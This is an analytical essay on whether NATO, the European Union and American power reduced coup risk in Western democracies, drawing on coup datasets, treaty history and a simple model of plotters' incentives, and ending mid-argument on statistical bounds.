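# Whether NATO, EU membership and US hegemony protected democracies from coups

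## What would it mean for outsiders to protect a democracy from a coup?

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state officials to overthrow their own government. After 1945 coups became an ordinary way of changing governments in much of the world, but they remained very rare in the rich democracies of Western Europe and North America. Some explanations are based on those countries' own wealth, institutions and military habits, and others on their ties to foreign powers. Most belonged to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949. Many also joined the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), and nearly all relied on American power in some way. On this second view, a general considering a coup had to reckon with foreign governments as well as his own, because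 they made the attempt damaging or pointless.

Europe had far fewer coup attempts than other regions between 1950 and 2010, and this difference needs explaining. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72 and Asia 59. Europe had 12, or 2.6 per cent of the total, and only a third of those succeeded.

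A regional share is a rough measure. It takes no account of how many countries a region has, and the list covers attempts against dictators as well as against elected governments. Missing cases probably do not explain the gap, though. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and checked doubtful events against press reports, mostly in the *New York Times*. Western newspapers followed Europe more closely than Africa or Asia, so an attempt that escaped their notice is less likely to have been a European one. (Powell and Thyne looked for a regional bias of this kind and found none that was statistically significant.)

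### What counts as a coup

In Powell and Thyne's definition, the plotters must aim at the chief executive. The Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959 but left him in office, so this counts as pressure rather than a coup. The plotters must also belong to the state, as soldiers, police or civilian officials. Foreigners may help them but may not remove the leader themselves, so the Iranian coup of 1953 counts despite the CIA's part in it, while the Tanzanian invasion that removed Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not. The attempt must be illegal and overt, meaning that somebody visibly moved to take power, but it need not be violent. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet leaders who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne still maintain their list of coup attempts by these rules. In August 2026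 they added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions were coming.

Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts. They sensibly leave out plots and rumours, because governments invent them to justify repression. But this means that if a colonel gives up at the planning stage because he fears what Washington would do, the dataset has no entry for him. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois does include conspiracies, though only those that somebody discovered. Its 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026 consist of 281 conspiracies, 408 attempted coups and 472 successful ones.

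A leader who is already in office can also seize unlawful power, usually called a self-coup or executive coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidates because the chief executive was the perpetrator, not the target. The count also excludes democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and media by an elected government, so a country can lose much of its democracy without a recorded coup. In *Why NATO Is More Than Democracy’s Best Defense* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2024), Person and McFaul name Hungary and Turkey as NATO members where democracy has eroded.

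Allies, international organisations or a dominant power protect a democracy from a coup if they make one less likely. This is hard to show, because an allied country may be safe from coups for other reasons.

### What the outsiders promised

In February 1948, the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia gained control of the government in Prague. NATO calls this a coup in its chronology, and Person and McFaul write that it helped convince Western leaders that they needed an alliance. Yet the treaty those leaders signed the next year offers little help to a government whose own army turns on it.

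Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. A coup by a country's own army would hardly count as such an attack. Even when Article 5 does apply, each ally owes only "such action as it deems necessary". *Willfully Vague*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, traces this vagueness to American reluctance to take on deep military obligations. Article 4 is more relevant to coups, though it requires only that members consult. They must do so whenever any one of them believes that the "territorial integrity, political independence or security" of a member is under threat, so an ally could plausibly raise a coup under it. NATO counts nine uses of Article 4 since 1949.

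The treaty's preamble does name democracy among the principles of the members' common heritage, and Article 2 commits them to "strengthening their free institutions". It is doubtful that the negotiators put much weight on these words. Hartov (2019), in *The North Atlantic Treaty*, says they drafted the preamble only weeks before the signing and wanted a short text with "popular appeal". The December 1948 draft, included in the *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors’ Committee* (1948), had no preamble, and its Article 2 mentioned the general welfare but not free institutions. According to the report, the negotiators also discussed a clause for expelling a member, found it difficult to express and recommended leaving it out. They recommended inviting Portugal, which was then a dictatorship.

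The final treaty therefore lets a member leave after the first twenty years but gives the others no way to remove it. A junta that took over a member state would keep the country's seat, as the Greek officers did after 1967 and the Turkish ones after 1980. Person and McFaul want the allies to amend the treaty so that they could suspend or even expel a member, with a very high bar for either step.

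The help American officials offered against a takeover from within depended on who was taking over. In May 1949 the State Department announced that member countries could use American arms against communist revolutions at home, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atlantic Treaty Arms May be Used to Fight Internal Communism*. That left open what the United States would do if anti-communist officers attempted a coup.

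The European Community started with no democratic entry test. Article 237 of its founding treaty, signed in Rome in 1957, read "Any European state may apply to become a member", and nothing else in the original treaties made democracy a condition (De Angelis and Karamouzi, 2017, *Enlargement and the EC’s evolving democratic identity 1962–1978*). The six founding governments knew of stricter wording and chose not to use it. Thomas (2017), in *Beyond identity*, found a working paper from the negotiations that set the proposed clause beside one from an abandoned draft treaty of 1953, which would have admitted only states that guaranteed human rights. The governments wanted to leave membership open to every European state that was not communist, and Thomas notes that the Community's officials soon listed Portugal among the countries to which they would offer association or membership.

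The democracy test for membership developed later, in stages. In January 1962, when Franco's Spain was about to ask for talks, the German socialist Willi Birkelbach presented a report to the European Parliament arguing that only democracies should be able to join. The Parliament had no formal say at the time. According to De Angelis and Karamouzi, the governments did not issue a written declaration until April 1978, when Greece, Spain and Portugal had all ended their dictatorships and applied. The declaration called representative democracy and human rights in each member state "indispensable" for membership. By December 1991 the condition was in treaty language. CVCE's *Conditions for accession*, a collection of documents on European integration, quotes the Maastricht summit as opening applications to European states whose systems of government are based on democracy.

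The Copenhagen criteria are the standard example of accession conditionality, the practice of making entry to an organisation depend on political reforms. The member states' leaders agreed them in Copenhagen in June 1993 as terms for the former communist countries. The European Council (1993) required a candidate to have achieved "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and the protection of minorities, along with a working market economy and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The criteria do not mention armies, so anyone who wanted to demand civilian control of the military had to read it into the phrase about stable institutions. They also bind candidates, and set no penalty for a member whose institutions fail after it has joined.

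US hegemony is harder to define because it is a position, not a treaty. After 1945 the United States was the main supplier of security, markets and recognition to its allies, but no document specified whom this protected, or from what. A president could therefore cut off a junta or recognise it within the week without breaking a promise. The State Department's announcement of May 1949 prepared the way for a one-year arms programme of 1.45 billion dollars, including 1.1 billion for Western Europe and 250 million for Greece and Turkey. Armies that depended on such supplies had good reason to care what the US government wanted, which was not always the survival of the elected government.

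### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say outsiders protected Western democracies from coups may mean that these democracies would have had coups without outside support. Or they may be making the weaker claim that outside support lowered a risk that conditions at home had already made small.

*Coups and regimes*, a dissertation that uses a later release of Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or about 4 per cent a year. A democracy that faced this average risk for 40 years would have a 1 − 0.96^40, or roughly 80 per cent, chance of at least one attempt. If a whole group of democracies saw none in that time, something must have kept their risk far below average, and an alliance would be a serious candidate.

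Now suppose that wealth and sound institutions had already reduced the yearly risk of a coup attempt to 0.1 per cent (an invented but not unreasonable figure), and that outside support then halved it. Over 40 years, a country's chance of an attempt would fall from about 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. Fifteen such countries would together expect 0.6 attempts without the support and 0.3 with it. The most likely outcome in both cases is no attempts, so nobody could tell from the historical record whether the support had made a difference.

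The world average is a poor guide to the coup risk Belgium or Canada would have faced without outside protection, because attempts are concentrated in certain countries. Bolivia accounts for 23 of the 491 attempts and Argentina for 20. So the dispute is mostly about how high that risk was. Only those who think it was high need outside protection to explain the lack of coups.

Person and McFaul make one of the most forceful cases for outside causes. Person teaches at the US Military Academy and McFaul is a former American ambassador to Russia, and their article is a celebratory piece for NATO's 75th anniversary. They argue that NATO kept American military power in Europe, that this security allowed the Marshall Plan and later the EU to succeed, and that prosperity followed. After the Cold War, they say, the prospect of membership pushed applicants to reform, and membership itself helped build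 agreement on civilian control of the armed forces. They come close to the strong claim when they give NATO an "essential role" in defending Western European democracy during the Cold War, but they are more careful about the newer members, for which they call membership one factor among several.

They are mainly concerned with the danger of communism, whether it came from Moscow or from parties at home. The essay treats coups by an ally's own officers as exceptions, in a few sentences on Greece and Turkey, where they argue that collective security helped democracy return. That may be true, but they credit the alliance with the recovery without holding it at all responsible for the coups.

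Older research explains coups by domestic conditions. John Londregan and Keith Poole's *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990) linked coups to low income and a history of earlier coups. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer's *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003) emphasized lasting features of state and society, such as the strength of civil society. On either account, a rich country with settled institutions and no recent coups should be fairly safe with or without allies.

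### What each claim predicts

| Where to look | Strong claim | Weak claim | Home conditions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of equal wealth, inside and outside | Far fewer coups inside | Slightly fewer inside | No difference |
| The years around entry | A sharp fall in risk | A small fall, perhaps too small to detect | No break in the existing trend |
| Crises | Allies act visibly and change the outcome | Allies act and sometimes tip the balance | Allied action makes no difference |
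| Withdrawal of support | Coups return | Risk rises a little | No change |

The comparison in the top row has to hold wealth constant, because rich countries have few coups in any case. It should also use coups per member-year (one country's membership for one year), because an organisation with thirty members will see more coups than one with six, other things being equal.

Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because organisations choose whom to admit. If they choose countries that are already safe from coups, members will look safer than non-members even if membership does nothing, which statisticians call a selection effect. Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, had met its requirements before they applied. Slovakia is a less clear case. The allies refused it an invitation in the first post-communist round because of its government's antidemocratic practices,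 and admitted it in 2004 after it had dealt with them. NATO may have been selecting a safe member or making one safe, and the reforms may well have come from both the offer of membership and Slovakia's own politics. A fall in coup risk that begins when entry becomes a realistic prospect, and does not occur in similar countries without that prospect, would be stronger evidence of protection than a low coup rate among members.

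When outside protection works well, there is no crisis to observe, because plotters who expect a coup to ruin them do not attempt one and allies do not have to act. Allies act visibly mainly where deterrence has already failed, so the crises on record are an unrepresentative sample of outside protection. They are still worth studying because they show whether allied governments did anything that a plotter could have feared.

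Withdrawals of foreign protection would be the best test of whether it prevents coups if they were more common and happened for reasons unrelated to the country's stability. A patron may cut support because a government is already close to falling, so a coup that follows is weak evidence that the support had been preventing one. A country that stays calm after its protector leaves may still have needed protection thirty years earlier, because the courts, parties and professional officer corps that developed under it may outlast it.

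## How could an ally, a union or a dominant power make a coup less likely, or more likely?

### The plotters' choice

To deter a coup, a foreign government has to change what the plotters expect to happen. Let p be the chance of success as the plotters see it, V the value to them of winning power, and C the cost to them of failing, which may mean prison or a firing squad. Doing nothing counts as zero. The plotters act if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

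pV > (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives p > C/(V + C), so the coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success, p, is above the threshold on the right.

Suppose that V and C are both 100 and that the plotters put their chances at 0.55. The threshold is 100/200, or 0.5, so they go ahead, with an expected gain of 55 against an expected loss of 45. Now suppose they expect foreign sanctions to reduce V, the value of power, to 60. The threshold rises to 100/160, or 0.625, and they no longer go ahead, because the expected gain falls to 33 while the expected loss stays at 45.

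These sanctions are heavier than they need to be. Cutting V below about 82 would be enough to stop the plotters, as would raising C above about 122 or lowering p below 0.5. But the plotters in the example were close to indifferent from the start. If they had put their chances at 0.9, outsiders would have had to cut V to about 11 to stop them. Sanctions therefore work best against plotters who already doubt that they can win. A foreign threat deters coups more effectively in a country whose own institutions make success doubtful than in a fragile one, though the stronger country also needs the threat less.

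*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) uses a fuller version of this model, in which the winners of a coup face a second decision. They can try to keep power, which is worth 1 to them and succeeds with probability β, or they can call elections and get m, the value to them of the policy preferred by the median voter (the one in the middle of the political range). V is the larger of β and m. If s is the value to the plotters of policy under the existing government, and failure leaves them with nothing, they do better on average by attempting a coup when pV is greater than s.

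Just after a free election, government policy is close to what the median voter wants. If new elections followed a coup, the plotters would end up where they began after risking everything. A coup therefore makes sense only if they expect to stay in power. An outside power that could reliably force a junta to hold free elections would remove the motive for a coup against a government that still represents its voters.

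Foreign pressure can fail to prevent a coup when a government has drifted away from its voters through corruption or repression. Goemans and Marinov call a coup in these conditions a "guardian coup", in which officers gain from a change of policy even if they soon hand power back. They give Turkey in 1960 and Portugal in 1974 as examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.6 and s is 0.4. If β is 0.8, the coup is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is more than s, so the plotters attempt it. If foreign pressure reduces β to 0.5 and m is only 0.4, the coup's expected value falls to 0.3 and they don't attempt it. If m is 0.7, the same pressure leaves the coup worth 0.42, so they still attempt it and hold elections afterwards.

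In an earlier draft, *Putsch for Democracy* (2008), Goemans and Marinov say that outsiders can affect the plotters' decision in two ways, by making power easier or harder to seize and by changing what it is worth afterwards. They think outsiders usually have more influence over what power is worth. A coup may be over before a foreign government has decided what to do, but a new junta needs money and recognition for months.

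### What the model leaves out

The simple model leaves out the risk that some officers face if they do nothing. In the example with sanctions, the coup had an expected value of 33 − 45, or −12. An officer who expects the government to dismiss or arrest him, and who puts that loss at more than 12, will still attempt it. Ideology can have a similar effect. Officers who believe they are saving the country from communism may accept years of isolation, so sanctions that would deter an ambitious colonel hardly lower V for them.

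The model also treats the plotters as one person with a fixed chance of success. In practice p depends on what many other officers do, and each is guessing what the rest will do. Singh, in *Seizing power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. He argues that coups are coordination games, in which people mainly want to end up on the same side as everyone else. According to a review in Australian Outlook, his successful coup-makers win by "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. The bluff can fail if someone with authority contradicts it in time. Goemans and Marinov note that during the attempted coup in Spain in 1981, the plotters forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to tell officers to keep away.

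If Singh is right, allies could reduce a coup's chance of success by quickly stating in public that they still recognise the elected government, because hesitating officers would then have reason to expect the coup to fail. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions whether coordination among officers explains as much as he thinks. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters gained control of the messages officers heard but still failed, because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. A statement from abroad would be unlikely to create that kind of loyalty so quickly.

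Still, there is some evidence that plotters weigh their chances. Coup attempts are rare and about half succeed, so *Coups and regimes* concludes that plotters mostly wait for good odds. That is a reasonable inference, though the success rate covers only plotters who went ahead.

### How outsiders can protect a government

Foreign troops stationed in a country can lower p if plotters think the troops would help the government. Allen, Campbell and colleagues (2023) argue in *US Military Deployments and the Risk of Coup d’État* that American deployments support the host government and its security forces, and also reduce V, what plotters could gain by winning. But foreign troops may stay in their barracks. Goemans and Marinov write that Western governments with soldiers in a country have been reluctant to join a local and possibly bloody struggle for power. They cite a survey of French interventions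 in Africa that found only three after 1990 in which France tried to change the course of a coup in progress. Plotters who know this record may doubt that foreign troops would intervene.

An alliance can also give an army a job outside politics. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, draws this idea from Michael Desch and Stanislav Andreski. Desch argued that an army facing a foreign threat is less inclined to enter domestic politics, which lowers V. Andreski argued that its resources and skills become less suited to use at home, which lowers p. For example, a tank division that trains for war on a distant frontier is badly placed to seize the capital. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that coup risk falls during prolonged conflict between states, and they think such conflict blocks many of the ways elites plot. This supports the argument about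 NATO only by analogy, because the alliance gave its European members an enemy to prepare for rather than a long war to fight.

A promise of defence may also lower p by making it safer for leaders to weaken or divide their own armies. Powell shows that leaders who fear a coup often do this even when it leaves the country more exposed to its enemies. But allies who want capable partners will press for a strong and unified army, so the effect could go either way.

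Refusing to recognise a coup government lowers V. General Manuel Orellana, who overthrew Guatemala's government at the start of the 1930s, resigned after the United States refused to recognise him. Later coup leaders also cared about foreign opinion. When Colonel Bokassa took power in the Central African Republic, he announced the abolition of the bourgeoisie in his first communiqué and promised to respect all foreign agreements.

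Losing trade and aid also lowers V, by an amount that depends on how much the country has to lose. Goemans and Marinov list several coups after which the EU suspended aid, including those in Haiti in 1991, Burundi in 1993 and Pakistan in 1999. Niger's government was one of the most dependent on foreign aid, which paid for about 80 per cent of its operating budget. Major Daouda Malam Wanké, whose presidential guard overthrew the president there in 1999, assured the EU that elections would come soon and asked for aid. The danger of losing European money had not stopped him from seizing power, but it probably affected what he did once he had it. A junta in a rich democracy would have little or no aid to lose. It would worry instead about losing access to export markets and foreign credit, which could matter far more to a small trading country.

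Careers in allied commands change both V and C. An officer with a good post at an allied headquarters loses it if he joins a coup that fails, and he may also lose it if the coup succeeds and the allies suspend cooperation. If the post is worth 10 to him and he would lose it either way, then in the original example V falls to 90 and C rises to 110. The threshold becomes 110/200, or 0.55, which cancels the plotters' whole advantage. Sanctions that took 10 from V alone would have raised the threshold only to about 0.53.

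Rahman (2026), in *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security*, makes a similar argument about defence cooperation agreements, which are bilateral treaties on training, arms and exercises with no promise of mutual defence. Most of the benefits are useful only to soldiers, so the government cannot easily divert them to other uses. The agreements typically last about a decade, and officers can expect the benefits to continue under later governments as long as nobody breaks the constitutional order. When the Egyptian army took power in 2013, the United States froze hundreds of millions of dollars in military financing and held back Apache helicopters. Rahman argues that such a cut-off hurts the army itself, unlike most trade sanctions.

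Allies may also pass on professional norms, especially the belief that soldiers should obey civilians. An officer who holds this belief gets less satisfaction from ruling, so V is lower for him. If his colleagues hold it too, fewer of them will follow a rebel, so p also falls. But officers can learn professional pride without obedience, and a corps that sees itself as competent, honest and separate from politicians may conclude that it could govern better than the politicians do.

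An ally or a union can make a coup less likely without threatening anyone, by reassuring elites who fear an elected government. Goemans and Marinov group together Franco's rising in Spain in 1936, Pinochet's coup in Chile in 1973 and the Greek colonels' coup of 1967, because each aimed to prevent or reverse a victory of the left. Landowners, businessmen and officers who expect an elected government to seize their property or lead to communism have little to lose from a coup. An alliance against the Soviet Union, or membership of a common market whose rules limit what any government can do to foreign trade and private business, could make an election defeat less alarming and so give them more to lose. This works only if the elites trust the guarantee more than they fear their opponents.

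### How outsiders can make a coup more likely

An ally's arms and training make an army stronger, including against its own civilian leaders. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) points out that when governments give soldiers more resources to make them less willing to attempt a coup, they also make them more able to carry one out. Training may be riskier than money or equipment. If an ally pays for a country's tanks, the government can spend what it saves on a rival police force or on keeping other elites loyal, but it cannot take back what its officers learned or the contacts they made while training abroad.

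War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017) cites Sedki Sobhy, who studied at the US Army War College in 2005 and was the second most important officer in the Egyptian coup. His American training did not prevent him from taking part, but he would have been a powerful general without it. The Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups* introduces an essay in which Calin Trenkov-Wermuth and Alexander Noyes argue that American counterterrorism strategy is increasing coup risk across West Africa. The notice opens with the attempt by special-forces soldiers to overthrow Benin's elected government in December 2025.

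Rahman thinks military cooperation protects governments, and these writers think some of it endangers them. Both could be right, because the same programme changes more than one term. Suppose that V and C are 100 and that p is 0.48, so there is no coup. Foreign training then raises p to 0.55, and a coup pays. But if the officers would lose foreign benefits worth 15 whether they won or lost, the threshold rises to 0.575 and it does not pay after all. On this reasoning, aid to an army is safest when officers are sure that a coup would end it. If they expect it to continue, it has only made them stronger. (The statistical studies that try to separate these effects come later.)

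A dominant power that supports coups against left-wing governments raises V, the value of power to the plotters. During the Cold War, officers in many countries could hope that Washington would welcome a coup against a government on the left. Goemans and Marinov cite a 1962 conversation in which President Kennedy and his ambassador to Brazil agreed to support military intervention there as long as it was against the left. If plotters expect recognition and new aid to raise the value of power from 100 to 150, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Plotters also have a reason to describe any government they dislike as communist.

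A coup can become more likely when it is unclear which faction an ally will back. A defence pact obliges its members to defend one another against attack, but it normally does not settle who should govern them. A general with friends in the Pentagon may believe that Washington would prefer him to the president, while the president believes the opposite. The general then overestimates p and V. The president sees less need to compromise with the army, which gives its officers more cause for complaint. At least one of them is wrong, but they may not find out which until the coup has happened.

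Leaders may also take risks because they expect rescue. Cottiero (2020), in *Cooperation in the Shadow of Future Crisis*, describes some regional organisations as mutual insurance clubs, whose members support one another now because they may need help later. The clubs are most valuable to leaders who are in danger of losing power or have committed extensive human rights violations. Such leaders have good reason to seek insurance. Powell counts 210 leaders who fell to coups between 1961 and 2005 and only 16 who fell to foreign intervention. He also draws on earlier work arguing that vulnerable leaders choose allies mainly to stay in office.

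Insurance of this kind lowers p, but as with other insurance, people who have it may take less care. A president who counts on foreign help can neglect his army's complaints, repress the opposition or ignore the courts, each of which gives others a stronger motive to remove him. He may even feel safe enough to attempt an executive coup, since clubs that protect sitting leaders may be slow to act against them.

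### When a threat deters

A foreign threat can deter plotters only if they know of it before they act. Cold War policy often made the foreign response hard to predict. In 1962 Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. When his brother Edward asked him what the difference was, he joked that he could tell only after thinking about it for a while. An Argentine or Peruvian officer could not have predicted his response. A written rule gives plotters clearer warning. According to Goemans and Marinov, for example, a provision in a 1997 American law required the president to suspend aid after a coup.

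Plotters must also believe the threat, however severe it is. In the first example, sanctions worth 40 were certain to follow, and they made the coup unattractive. If plotters think the sanctions will follow only with probability q, the expected value of power is 100 − 40q, and the coup becomes unattractive only when q is above about 0.45.

Plotters often have grounds to think that foreign governments will tolerate a coup once it has succeeded. According to a guide to coups from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reversing one usually takes quick and decisive action, and success depends on how much support and control the ousted leader still has. Once the new rulers are secure, foreign governments must choose between punishing them and keeping relations good. Plotters can foresee this, and if their country has an important air base or borders an enemy of the alliance,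 they may reasonably expect the punishment to be mild and short. An alliance's threats may therefore be least convincing to the countries it most wants to keep. A rule that makes punishment automatic helps, provided that officials cannot avoid it by declining to call the event a coup.

Finally, the plotters must care about what they would lose. Goemans notes in *A coup for democracy* that a major source of aid to poor countries disappeared almost overnight when the Soviet Union collapsed. Before then, a junta that lost Western money could hope to replace it with money from Moscow. Any rival patron with money to spend weakens Western threats in the same way. It also matters who bears the loss. Trade sanctions may ruin farmers and shopkeepers while the officers live well, in which case V hardly changes. Travel bans, frozen foreign accounts and an end to military cooperation affect the plotters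 more directly.

Deterring coups conflicts with repairing the damage afterwards. If outsiders promise to restore relations as soon as a junta holds free elections, military rule will probably be shorter. But officers who never meant to keep power can then expect only a light penalty, so a coup is more attractive to them than it would be if outsiders threatened to break relations permanently.

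## Did NATO democracies have fewer coups than similar countries outside NATO?

NATO members had at least 11 coup attempts between 1950 and 2025, six of which succeeded. Ten were in Turkey, Greece and Portugal, the alliance's poorest members for most of the Cold War, and the other was in France. The comparison with countries outside NATO therefore depends largely on how one treats those three members.

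### The attempts on record

| Date | Country | Outcome | Government targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 1960 | Turkey | Succeeded | Elected |
| April 1961 | France | Failed | Elected |
| February 1962 | Turkey | Failed | Elected |
| May 1963 | Turkey | Failed | Elected |
| 21 April 1967 | Greece | Succeeded | Caretaker cabinet in a parliamentary democracy |
| December 1967 | Greece | Failed | Dictatorship |
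| 12 March 1971 | Turkey | Succeeded | Elected |
| 25 November 1973 | Greece | Succeeded | Dictatorship |
| 25 April 1974 | Portugal | Succeeded | Dictatorship |
| 12 September 1980 | Turkey | Succeeded | Elected |
| 15 July 2016 | Turkey | Failed | Elected |

These events fit the definition Powell and Thyne use. Atlan's *What 66 Years of Data Tells Us* (2016), a data company's analysis of their dataset, counts six Turkish attempts. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* also counts six, with successes in 1960, 1971 and 1980. Aslan's *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed or fail?* (2020) attributes the three failures and the 1960 success to officers acting outside the chain of command. Only one of those four attempts succeeded, while the top commanders succeeded both times they intervened, in 1971 and 1980.

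For the other countries, The World's *A brief history of coups in NATO nations* (2016) lists the French generals' coup attempt in 1961, the Greek colonels' coup in April 1967 and the Greek king's failed counter-coup that December. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* confirms that Powell and Thyne's data include the Greek coup of 1973 and the Portuguese coup of 1974. It classes the Greek coup as a reshuffle within the regime and the Portuguese coup as a change of regime.

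Eight of the 11 attempts targeted democracies, if we count the weak Turkish governments of 1962 and 1963, which ruled under pressure from the officers who had taken power in 1960. The other three, including the Portuguese coup that led to democracy, targeted dictatorships. Those three are evidence about whether NATO prevented coups, but not about whether it protected democracy.

Portugal's total is the least certain. Soldiers there also revolted in January 1962, March 1974, March 1975 and November 1975, and failed each time. Some of these revolts were small or had unclear aims, and none challenged an established democracy. Counting all four would bring the total to 15.

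### Disputed cases

France in May 1958 matters most because, if it counts as a coup, it would be the only successful one in one of NATO's richer members. French soldiers seized control in Algeria and Corsica and demanded that Charles de Gaulle take over the government. The politicians invited him to do so about 15 hours before the soldiers were due to move against Paris. The World calls this a coup that succeeded without taking power.

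Parliament then voted de Gaulle into office, which is a reason to leave the case out. Powell and Thyne exclude lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's public advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008. But seizing Corsica was unlawful, and the vote would probably have gone differently without it. It is reasonable to calculate the rates both with and without this case.

Two Turkish cases raise the same problem. In March 1971 General Memduh Tağmaç gave Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel an ultimatum, and Demirel resigned. According to Quartz's *A brief history of recent military coups in Turkey*, the army then oversaw a series of transitional governments until 1973 without taking power directly. In 1997 the generals presented their demands as recommendations at a National Security Council meeting. The prime minister agreed to some of them and resigned soon afterwards, according to ADST,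 an American association that collects diplomats' recollections.

Quartz and Atlan count the Turkish military's 1971 intervention as a coup, but not its 1997 intervention. *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* (Esen 2020) includes both, and so counts four civilian governments toppled by the armed forces. The two events differ in degree, since the military's threat was more explicit in 1971.

Other datasets handle forced resignations differently. The Cline Center has a separate category for leaders who resign under an imminent threat of illegal removal. In *List of coups and coup attempts*, the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv reproduces this rule with a copy of an earlier Cline list. The copy omits country names but includes a successful coup on 30 June 1997 in which the military forced a resignation. This entry is very probably Turkish, because Turkey's next government took office that day. *Coup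 d’État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) is stricter. It counts a coup as successful only if the new executive holds power for a month, and it excludes some coerced resignations from its coup count.

The World also lists two Italian cases. In 1964 security chiefs, with the president's backing, planned to act against a centre-left government that the United States supported. In 1970 neo-fascists plotted to seize government buildings, but The World itself reports that the press exposed the plot before they could launch it. Neither case involved the open move against the government that Powell and Thyne require.

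The Cline Center records the events of 6 January 2021 at the US Capitol as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its term for an executive coup. The events do not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the sitting president was not the target.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey was genuine, which some writers have doubted, and disputes the claim that Turkey was an unlikely place for one. Going into 2016, the forecasters Andy Beger and Mike Ward had ranked Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, 11th in the world for the risk of a failed coup.

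Adding France in 1958 and Turkey in 1997 would raise the total from 11 to 13, while removing Turkey in 1971 would lower it from 11 to 10. These changes matter little for the alliance as a whole, but adding France would raise the count for members other than Turkey, Greece and Portugal from one to two.

Agreement between the coup datasets is weaker confirmation than it appears, because their compilers copied from one another. The Cline Center added Powell and Thyne's events to the second version of its dataset, and later added 66 more from the cases Powell and Thyne had discarded. Marshall and Marshall checked their list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases. *Sourcing and bias in the study of coups* criticizes researchers for repeatedly producing "new" datasets with the same dependence on international news reports. This dependence matters less for NATO members, because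 the Western press followed them closely.

### Coups per member-year

NATO had 1,464 member-years from 1950 to 2025, counting each country from the year it joined and the 12 founders from 1950. The founders account for 912 of these, Greece and Turkey 148, Germany 71, Spain 44, the 14 former communist countries 284, and Finland and Sweden 5.

| Members | Member-years | Attempts | Attempts per 100 member-years | Successes |
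|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,464 | 11 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Greece, Turkey and Portugal | 224 | 10 | 4.5 | 6 |
| All others | 1,240 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

The overall rate is between about 0.7 and 0.9 per cent a year, depending on which disputed cases are counted, and the four extra Portuguese risings would raise it to about 1 per cent. Adding France in 1958 raises the rate for the other members to 0.16 per cent. Counting only democracies excludes the Portuguese dictatorship, the Greek junta and the years of direct military rule in Turkey, which leaves about 1,427 member-years with eight attempts, or 0.56 per cent a year, and four successes.

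Greece, Turkey and Portugal together had coup attempts at about the same rate as the world overall, about 4 per cent a year. Turkey's rate alone was 8 per cent. If NATO membership lowered the risk in these countries, their risk without it must have been very high. That is possible for Turkey, but there is little independent reason to believe it of all three.

Removing the countries with the worst records automatically improves the average for the rest, so separating these three requires a reason other than their coups. Their low income is a good reason, because it would have distinguished them in 1952, before any of the coups in the table. The remaining 1,240 member-years still make NATO's record look slightly better than it should, because 76 of them belong to Iceland, which has no army.

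The attempts were also concentrated in time, with ten of the 11 occurring by 1980. That was a rate of 2.2 per cent over 456 member-years. Since then there has been one attempt in 1,008 member-years, or 0.1 per cent. Coups became less common worldwide too. According to Atlan, the world average fell from 12.3 attempts a year in the 1960s to 2.9 after 2000. But the fall inside NATO was steeper, and it can't be due to joining the alliance, since Turkey, Greece and Portugal were members throughout. Either conditions inside those countries improved, or the allies began to treat coups differently, or other outside ties mattered more.

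### Democracies outside the alliance

Five European democracies stayed out of NATO for all or most of the period from 1950 to 2025. Switzerland and Ireland each contribute 76 years, Sweden 74 and Finland 73 before they joined, and Austria 71, counted from 1955, when the four occupying powers agreed to leave. None of them had a coup attempt in these 370 country-years.

The neutrals had no coup attempts in 370 country-years, a better record than NATO's overall rate of 0.75 per cent a year. At that rate, they would have expected 2.8 attempts, and the chance of having none would have been about 6 per cent. But the neutrals were mostly much richer than Turkey or Portugal, so it is fairer to compare them with the other NATO members, which had one attempt in 1,240 country-years.

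The neutral countries' record is too short to conclude from those two figures that NATO made no difference to rich countries. If a country has a chance r of a coup attempt in any year, its chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest yearly risk that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. For small r, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of something that has not yet happened the rule of three.

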